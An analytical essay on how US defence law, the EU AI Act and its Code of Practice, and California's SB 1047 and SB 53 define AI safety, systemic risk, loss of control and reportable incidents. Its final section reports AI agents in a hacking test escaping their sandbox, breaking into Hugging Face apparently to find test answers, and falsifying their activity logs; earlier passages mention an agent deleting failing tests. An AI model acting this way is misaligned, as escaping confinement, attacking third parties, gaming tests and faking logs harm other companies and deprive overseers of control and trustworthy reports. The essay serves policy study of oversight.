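The department had to form the committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. His letter suggested that the committee look at competition with China. As of 30 June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed whether the department had formed the committee or whether the committee had met. They say this isn't necessarily a cause for concern, since the department doesn't have to announce either step. There seems to have been no announcement since then.

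The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee might meet only three or four times before then. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have demanding jobs, so they may leave the work to subordinates with less authority to settle disagreements. After the report, the committee continues until section 1535 expires on 31 December 2027, but Congress set it no further deadlines.

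Section 1533 gives Congress more chances to intervene, because the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of four steps, from forming the team to finishing the assessments. The department does not have to publish those briefings, so outsiders may learn more from the single report under section 1535.

Neither section provides research grants. Their effect on alignment research would be indirect, for example if Congress funded work on technical guardrails because of the report, or if the framework led the department to demand better evidence from companies that sell it models.

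### The department's AI strategy

Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law. In it he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Here "alignment", a word Congress left out of section 1535, could mean AI alignment or agreement between offices. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, treats the sentence as a sign that the department tolerates more risk from AI than these parts of the act suggest. The strategy also calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down.

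Hegseth cannot use a strategy to cancel duties that Congress imposed, but he has considerable influence over how the department carries them out. Kraus expects that the assessment framework may turn out less focused on safety than the statute implies, and the act's wording would allow this. Congress asked for guardrails only "to the extent practical", and section 1533 is partly meant to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models. The act and the strategy therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

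The timetable also favours speed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise its buying procedures within 120 days so that it could rapidly bring in the most advanced models. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that by September up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. He said the department previously had perhaps 80,000 AI users. He acknowledged that AI carries risks but rejected calls to slow its development, comparing a slowdown to unilateral disarmament.

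The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on findings by Congress's audit office.

In November the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, following the President's order on terminology. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that its mission stayed the same. The office's chief leads the team that assesses models under section 1533. Congress created a separate body to plan for AGI, the committee under section 1535, and the chief is only one of its many members.

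### The act for 2027

Congress had not passed the defence act for 2027 by early December 2026, so both sections remained as enacted. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final text, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had made the timing harder to predict, because Republicans wanted to pass their priorities before they lost control of both chambers (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

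Basumallik and colleagues mention no amendment to section 1533 or 1535 in their account of the committee drafts. The drafts contain provisions on reporting AI incidents within the department and on using AI agents at scale. Both chambers' drafts also cover autonomous weapons. The House version would require procedures to identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version has more detailed rules and keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Either version would, if enacted, give the department firmer duties on human control of weapons than section 1535 gives it for advanced AI in general.

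## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has two sets of rules that describe risk in different terms. The first covers AI systems that companies sell or use for particular purposes, such as sorting job applications, and refers to risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights". The second covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which many companies build into their own products. For the most capable of these models, the Act uses the term "systemic risk". Both sets of rules put duties on companies, unlike the US AI Initiative Act, so a court may one day have to decide what these terms mean.

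### Health, safety and fundamental rights

EU legislators based the Act on the method they already used for products such as toys and machinery, in which a manufacturer must show that a product meets safety requirements before selling it. They added the protection of rights, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes the result as a hybrid of product-safety regulation and fundamental-rights law.

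The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. The provider must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

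The Act defines a "safety component" partly as one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, which is close to NIST's definition of "safe", but it does not define "safety". A model that rejects qualified women would therefore normally threaten a fundamental right, not safety. The distinction makes little practical difference under the Act, because a provider has the same duties for both kinds of risk.

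The hiring model is clearly a high-risk system, but the agent that deletes failing tests probably is not, because Annex III does not include software repair.

One of the duties, human oversight under Article 14, concerns control, but it follows the deployed-systems reading. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the provider must help them stay aware that they may trust its output too much. The provider designs this oversight for a particular purpose, and assesses the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a hiring model, for example, does not have to consider how people would control a system more capable than they are.

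The word "ethical" has very little legal force in the Act. Recital 27 lists seven non-binding ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, including "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". A company that ignored them would not break the law for that reason alone, though the legislators wanted them to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

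Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In an amendment to the Act, the Council of the EU (2026) repeated the aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but noted that the technical standards that providers need were late. The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models had already started in August 2025. For now, the developer of a very capable model has duties about systemic risk, while the company with the biased hiring model mainly has to comply with older laws on discrimination and data protection.

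### What "systemic risk" means

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later, during the negotiations, and Carey describes systemic risk as a late addition in response to it. Three articles matter most:

- Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.
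- Article 51 settles which models have systemic risk. "High-impact" capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate other models.
- Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against cyberattacks.

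"Safety" is only one of the things a systemic risk can endanger, so providers' obligations do not depend only on what that word means. None of the three articles mentions alignment or loss of control.

### The words from Bletchley

Alignment appears in the preamble, in recital 110, where the legislators noted that international approaches had drawn attention to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (European Commission, *Recital 110*).

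That phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed to on 1 November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase when discussing the most capable general-purpose models. Elsewhere it mentions fairness, bias and privacy as issues that AI raises more generally.

Most of the other risks in that part of the recital come from a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 had published two days earlier. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and "harmful bias and discrimination". The EU's drafters combined the two sources into one list without ranking the items. Alignment and discrimination therefore have the same legal status in recital 110, which mattered when experts had to choose between them.

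The dates also show roughly when the phrase entered the Act. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Both positions predate the documents from which the phrase could have been copied. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the compromise text that the member states' ambassadors approved on 2 February 2024 contained the phrase. It must have been added in the three months before that approval, which left little time for public debate on what it meant.

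### Whether systemic risk includes loss of control

A recital cannot add a duty, as the Court of Justice held in the case about Belgian Blue cattle, so loss of control has to fit the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

If the Commission fined a company for never testing whether people could still stop its model, the company might argue that no article mentions such a test, and that EU law requires a rule to be clear before anyone pays a penalty under it. It might also argue that the definition covers only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and that a model escaping human control is neither.

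The company's argument from silence is weak. Article 3(65) does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks either, because the legislators defined systemic risk by what it endangers and left open how the danger arises. A powerful system that nobody could correct or stop would endanger public security and society as a whole. Loss of control also fits the opening of the definition unusually well. It is a risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, because weaker models are easy to switch off.

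Other binding provisions slightly support the view that the Act covers alignment. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it, so it includes a failure in the laboratory before the model is sold. Annex XIII lists a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for designating models. That criterion only helps to decide which models the rules cover, but it would be odd for the legislators to care about a model's autonomy and not about whether people can control it.

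The Act's purpose under Article 1 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. This purpose is broad enough to support almost any duty, so it adds little by itself, but it does make a reading of the Act that leaves out one of the most severe risks harder to defend.

The argument about foreseeability is harder to answer. Recital 110 helps, since the legislators would hardly have asked for attention to a risk they thought nobody could foresee. But a provider could accept that loss of control is a systemic risk in general and still maintain that its own model is too weak to pose it. Resolving that dispute depends on tests of the model, not on the recital.

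On balance, systemic risk includes loss of control, because the article already supports that reading and the recital confirms it. By the same reasoning, it includes some discrimination, since the definition expressly covers fundamental rights and the recital mentions bias.

### Carey's criticism

Carey thinks the legislators made uncertainty permanent in the law when they should have reduced it. "High-impact" capabilities are whatever the best models can do, so the category changes each time a company releases a better one. The computing threshold also depends on past models. About 25 models exceeded it in 2025, but this does not indicate what harm any of them might do, because a model above the threshold could be harmless and one below it could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure.

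Carey compares the problem with EU rules on fishing nets. Legislators set the mesh size on scientific advice that stocks would recover if small fish escaped. Experts later questioned this advice because catching the large fish left fewer to breed large offspring. Fishermen could still measure their nets, but the definition of systemic risk gives companies nothing as definite to check their models against.

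As a result, Carey argues, companies end up deciding what the category contains. They have most of the technical expertise and will tend to concentrate on risks they can measure. Carey uses this to explain why a draft of the EU's code of practice treated risks to fundamental rights as optional.

The first part of this criticism is convincing, although an open category also has advantages. If the legislators had made a fixed list in 2021, when they had no rules on general-purpose models, they would very likely have omitted loss of control. The explanation for the treatment of rights is less convincing, because the same draft made loss of control compulsory, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that either. A company can also measure some kinds of discrimination quite easily by comparing rejection rates.

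### How the Code of Practice changed

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice that identify types of systemic risk and ways to manage them. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, and more than a thousand interested parties took part. The experts who led the safety and security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about loss of control, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

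The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was explicitly provisional and said that a passage might be unchanged simply because the drafters had not yet got to it. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Only two of its eighteen commitments applied to all general-purpose models, and the other sixteen were for models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the Code's requirements therefore depended on the meaning of "systemic risk".

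In the *Fortune* article *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, Meyer (2025) compared the drafts. The table adds loss of control and the final Code to his comparison.

| Version | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination | Disinformation and threats to elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Providers must assess it | A systemic risk to consider | Named as a systemic risk |
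| Second draft | Providers must assess it | A systemic risk to consider | Covered as "large-scale manipulation" |
| Third draft | Providers must assess it | Optional | Harmful manipulation compulsory, other risks to democracy optional |
| Final Code | Providers must assess it | Providers must consider whether it is systemic | Harmful manipulation compulsory, other risks to democracy considered |

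#### The objections

Two weeks after the third draft, several politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, signed first. They said that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention" of their agreement, and that a code could not narrow a law in this way.

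The lawmakers thought the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks a provider must assess. High-impact capabilities determine whether a model is covered. Once it is, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. The lawmakers compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess a range of risks because of their size. They also relied on case law under which only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject.

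Rights groups made a similar argument based on the Act's preamble. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that recital 110 expressly mentions bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. It added that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The code's third draft made privacy optional and did not mention the environment.

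A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that a developer that had not selected discrimination as a risk could argue that it had nothing to share with companies building on its model. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on a large general-purpose model, for example, needs to know how the model treats men and women, and may have no way to find out except by asking the developer. The groups also feared that later technical standards would copy the Code and treat rights as background information.

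#### The replies

Two days after the lawmakers' letter, Schaake told Meyer that it had strong wording on the law's scope and that the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone on the final version. The Commission reserved its position. Benifei suspected that pressure from the Trump administration had played a part, but left a meeting with the Commission's experts expecting improvements.

The drafters gave a fuller answer in a July statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They wrote that the definition centers on risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this part of the Act. Since hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, they asked the Commission to clarify that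 the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

On the drafters' view, ordinary hiring bias is not a systemic risk, because much weaker models have it too. This view better explains the words "specific to", which add little on the lawmakers' reading. But if it excluded all discrimination, it would be hard to explain why the legislators included fundamental rights in the definition and discrimination in the recital.

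Both parts of the definition make sense if it covers risks to rights that depend on what the most capable models can do. For example, thousands of employers might let one model run their whole recruitment process because no weaker model could do the job. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejected at one company would then probably face the same error at the next. The final Code allows this reading but does not require it.

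### What providers must assess

The final chapter appeared on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require a provider to identify four risks for every model with systemic risk, whatever the provider thinks of them. CSET lists them as:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
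- harmful manipulation.

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions misalignment as one possible cause. A signatory therefore cannot argue that the subject appears only in a recital.

The provider must also list other risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, using five broad types in an appendix. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a guide from a Dutch organisation, these are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

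A provider can have different duties for two faults in the same model. Suppose the model ranks women lower than equally qualified men and sometimes hides failed tests from the people supervising it. The provider must examine the concealment as part of its work on loss of control. It must also list the bias as a possible risk, which the third draft did not require. But it may then conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because older models have the same bias, and do nothing more about it. A company that uses the model for recruitment would still have duties under the high-risk rules, but only from December 2027.

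For each systemic risk it identifies, the provider develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process. Carey's point about delegation still applies, because the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

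Other provisions address risks further in the future than those covered by the high-risk rules. Providers must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. They must consider models they are developing or using themselves as well as those they sell. The chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A signatory would therefore find it hard to justify delaying work on loss of control by citing a lack of data.

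Benifei accepted the result. He and Michael McNamara lead Parliament's working group on the Act. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting but thought the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

#### A voluntary code

No provider has to sign the Code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Virkkunen recommending it as "a clear, collaborative route to compliance". Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

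A company that does not sign the Code still has its duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. It could argue again that systemic risk does not include loss of control, but it would probably lose, for the reasons above, and it would be departing from a method that most of its competitors follow. Signing does not prove that a company has complied either, because the Code describes itself as a guide and states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

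The Code therefore determines what most developers do, but the meaning of the Act remains unsettled. The Court of Justice could hold that the Code's drafters read the Act too narrowly on rights, as the lawmakers argued, or too broadly on loss of control.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them with fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

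The Commission would normally begin by asking the provider for documents and information under Article 91, after an informal dialogue if necessary. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, through its ordinary interface or by other means, including access to its source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

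Because of these powers, the meaning of "systemic risk" matters more than the meaning of "safety" does for the American and British institutes, which depend on agreements with developers. The Commission can demand test results on loss of control from an unwilling company. It could also ask why a provider had left discrimination off its list of risks. If it fined the provider for a poor answer, the Court of Justice would have an opportunity to interpret Article 3(65).

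To use its powers well, the AI Office needs staff who can judge a company's evidence. The experts who wrote the safety chapter recommended that the office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They cited the UK institute, which has no regulation to enforce, as the example to follow in recruiting specialists.

### Buying tests for each risk

The AI Office is also paying outside organisations to help it test models. Its tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), has six lots. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts, lists the sum for each lot.

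| Lot | Subject | Maximum sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The total of €9.08 million matches the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A copy of the notice from July 2025, on a Romanian procurement site, gives the European Commission's estimate as €9.33 million. The amounts for individual lots may therefore have changed slightly.

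In this tender, "AI safety" has the inclusive meaning, covering both loss of control and bias, but the money is divided unevenly. Loss of control gets about a fifth of the planned total, while sociotechnical risks get about an eighth, even though they include several kinds of harm. The four risks that providers must always assess have one lot each, and everything else shares Lot 5. Officials could give rights more weight by changing these proportions in the next tender, without amending the Act.

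The work consists of specific tasks, unlike the open-ended research that the NSF or the UK institute funds. Contractors on the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm might occur and at what point a model would be too dangerous. They also build new tests that the Commission keeps private, which should make it harder for developers to train models to pass them. They carry out special studies when the AI Office needs them, such as measuring how much a model helps someone attempt a dangerous task.

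SamuelK complained that organisations with real knowledge of AI safety were not applying, and that general consultancies won such contracts by default. His company sells help with bids, so he had a reason to encourage more of them. The award of Lot 1 does not fit his account. It went to FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that works on alignment among other subjects, together with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the risk specialists SaferAI. Their work will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also try to break models' safeguards as a subcontractor on harmful manipulation.

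The sociotechnical work went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code. It and its partners will develop ways to model these risks and tests to assess them. The Code requires providers to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they list the risks that might be systemic. If the new tests showed that a bias was worse, or spread further, in the most capable models, and the AI Office published the results, a provider could no longer easily dismiss that bias as a fault every model shares.

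## California's frontier AI law and the bill vetoed before it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers of the most capable models have to plan for "catastrophic risk" and report "critical safety incidents". The law defines the harms it covers, including the number of deaths. Its definitions follow the advanced-AI reading, so the biased hiring model falls outside them. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the same subject.

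### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to write a safety protocol and to have an outside firm audit them every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

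The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

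This definition was much more precise than "safety", but lawyers could still have argued about what it covered. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the last item covered unlisted harms of similar severity. Someone might have claimed that discrimination by one model across the country was just as severe, though "public safety and security" suggests physical danger and attacks. The definition did not name loss of control, which would have counted only if it caused a harm the definition covered.

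Some of the bill's supporters had wider concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which listed risks ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction after a loss of control. The bill's definition covered only the severe end of that range, and a judge could not have used the letter to extend it to inequality.

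### The veto

Newsom objected mostly to which models the bill covered, not to how it defined harm. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power behind a model or on its actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

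Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or makes critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He said it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as quoted by The Decoder. His objection resembles the reasoning behind the EU's high-risk rules, which base a provider's duties on what a system is for. Under that reasoning, a small model that decides who gets a job would need more attention than a very large one that writes poems.

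The argument is strong for harms that depend on how people use a system but weaker for loss of control, because a developer can lose control of a model before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI did in 2026. A post on the blog thezvi made a related objection, that a state cannot enforce limits on what people do with a dangerous system once it exists. If small models can be just as dangerous, that is as much a reason to widen the bill as to reject it.

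### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

Newsom convened a working group of AI experts. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to draw on the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new bill kept the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised that approach. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

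The duties that remained in SB 53 were mostly about disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standard for doing so. Newsom probably signed the bill more because of these lighter duties than because of any change in the definitions. The legislature responded to his point about small models only with a finding that they might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

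The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
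- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item puts loss of control in the binding text, whereas in the EU AI Act a lawyer has to infer it from a general definition and a recital. The item also applies regardless of why the model evades control, so the state would not have to prove that the model had misaligned goals. That would be hard to prove, because researchers often can't agree on what a model's goals are.

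The legislature separately defined a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
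3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth category is the only one that does not require actual harm, and the closest to what alignment researchers study. Under NIST's definition of "safe", a model that deceives its evaluators is not unsafe for that reason alone. Under California's law, the same deception can be a reportable safety incident if it also shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

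The table compares the main terms of the vetoed bill and the law.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Evading human control | Not named in the definition of harm | Named |
| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not included |
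| Reportable incident | No actual harm needed | Actual harm needed in three of four categories |
| Deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services (any suitable authority in urgent cases) |

### What the definitions leave out

If thousands of employers used one frontier model to sort job applications, and it ranked women below equally qualified men, the lost wages might well exceed $1 billion. But the losses would come from many thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident, and the model would have done none of the three things SB 53 lists. It is also doubtful whether a job that someone never had counts as property. A lawyer could at least argue that the harm fits the EU's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights.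 SB 53 leaves no realistic way to make such an argument for this harm, or for most invasions of privacy and most misinformation.

The legislature excluded some severe harms too. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not normally cover a military operation that used a frontier model. It also leaves out help that a model gives by repeating information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

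Developers must report some harms that fall below the thresholds for catastrophic risk, depending on the cause. If an agent escaped its developer's control and disrupted a hospital's computers, and twelve patients died, the deaths would be too few for a catastrophic risk, but the developer would still have to report the incident because loss of control had caused death. If the agent did the same thing because hospital staff had set it up badly, nobody would have lost control of it in the usual sense, and the developer would probably have nothing to report.

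One defence of the thresholds is that the duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, so discrimination by an employer in California is still illegal even though it falls below the thresholds. The numbers also avoid some of the vagueness that Carey criticised in the EU's "systemic risk". But they are most useful after a disaster, when someone can count the victims. Beforehand, a developer still has to judge whether more than 50 deaths are a foreseeable and material risk, and two careful companies could easily disagree about that.

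California has also made these numbers harder to update than the computing threshold. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to amend that definition itself.

### CalCompute and its undefined words

SB 53 also contains vague wording like that Congress used in 2020. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, in a way that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the legislature defined none of these adjectives. The summary at the front of SB 1047 describes CalCompute in the same four words, so the legislature did not clarify them during the year of redrafting that produced numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk.

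The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't settle what "safe" means in the provisions on CalCompute. It applies only to the chapter on frontier developers, which is in the Business and Professions Code, while the CalCompute provisions are in the Government Code. The legislature had good reason to treat the two differently. A developer that ignores its duties under the chapter can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, so it needs to know what those duties cover. The CalCompute provisions impose no fine if the computing cluster isn't sustainable enough.

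The inclusive reading fits CalCompute best. The word "equitable" and the instruction to expand access to computing power both concern fairness, and nothing in the text excludes alignment. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill described the cluster as a platform "to expand safe and equitable AI research". Teams studying how agents cheat on tests or bias in hiring could both ask for computing time on that basis.

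The consortium must recommend a process for deciding which users and projects CalCompute will support. Its 14 members would include four people from universities and laboratories, four technical experts, three representatives of labour organisations, and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. They would have much influence over what "safe" came to mean in practice, much as programme staff did at the NSF.

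The CalCompute provisions, including the four adjectives, take effect only if the state appropriates funds for them, and SB 53 itself provides no money. Funding for the consortium would not cover the cost of building the cluster. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must estimate that cost and suggest possible sources of funding.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. This was the same kind of failure as when the agent deleted failing tests, but this one harmed another company.

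#### Testing the four categories

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the intrusion under SB 53's definition. Three of the definition's four categories require harm that did not occur. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was limited. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are both on the list for catastrophic risk, but that category also requires deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

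The remaining category, deception, has three parts. The first is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers rely on such logs to monitor agents, so the case that these agents deceived OpenAI is now considerably stronger.

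The second question is whether the law exempts the incident because it happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox.

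The third part, whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability increase the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that an intrusion with limited losses falls far short of mass injury. But the agents showed that they could get out of a closed environment, attack a real company and falsify the record. A regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence that the risk was higher than anyone had assumed, and a court might accept either view.

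State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, but the office later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that the legislature had not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

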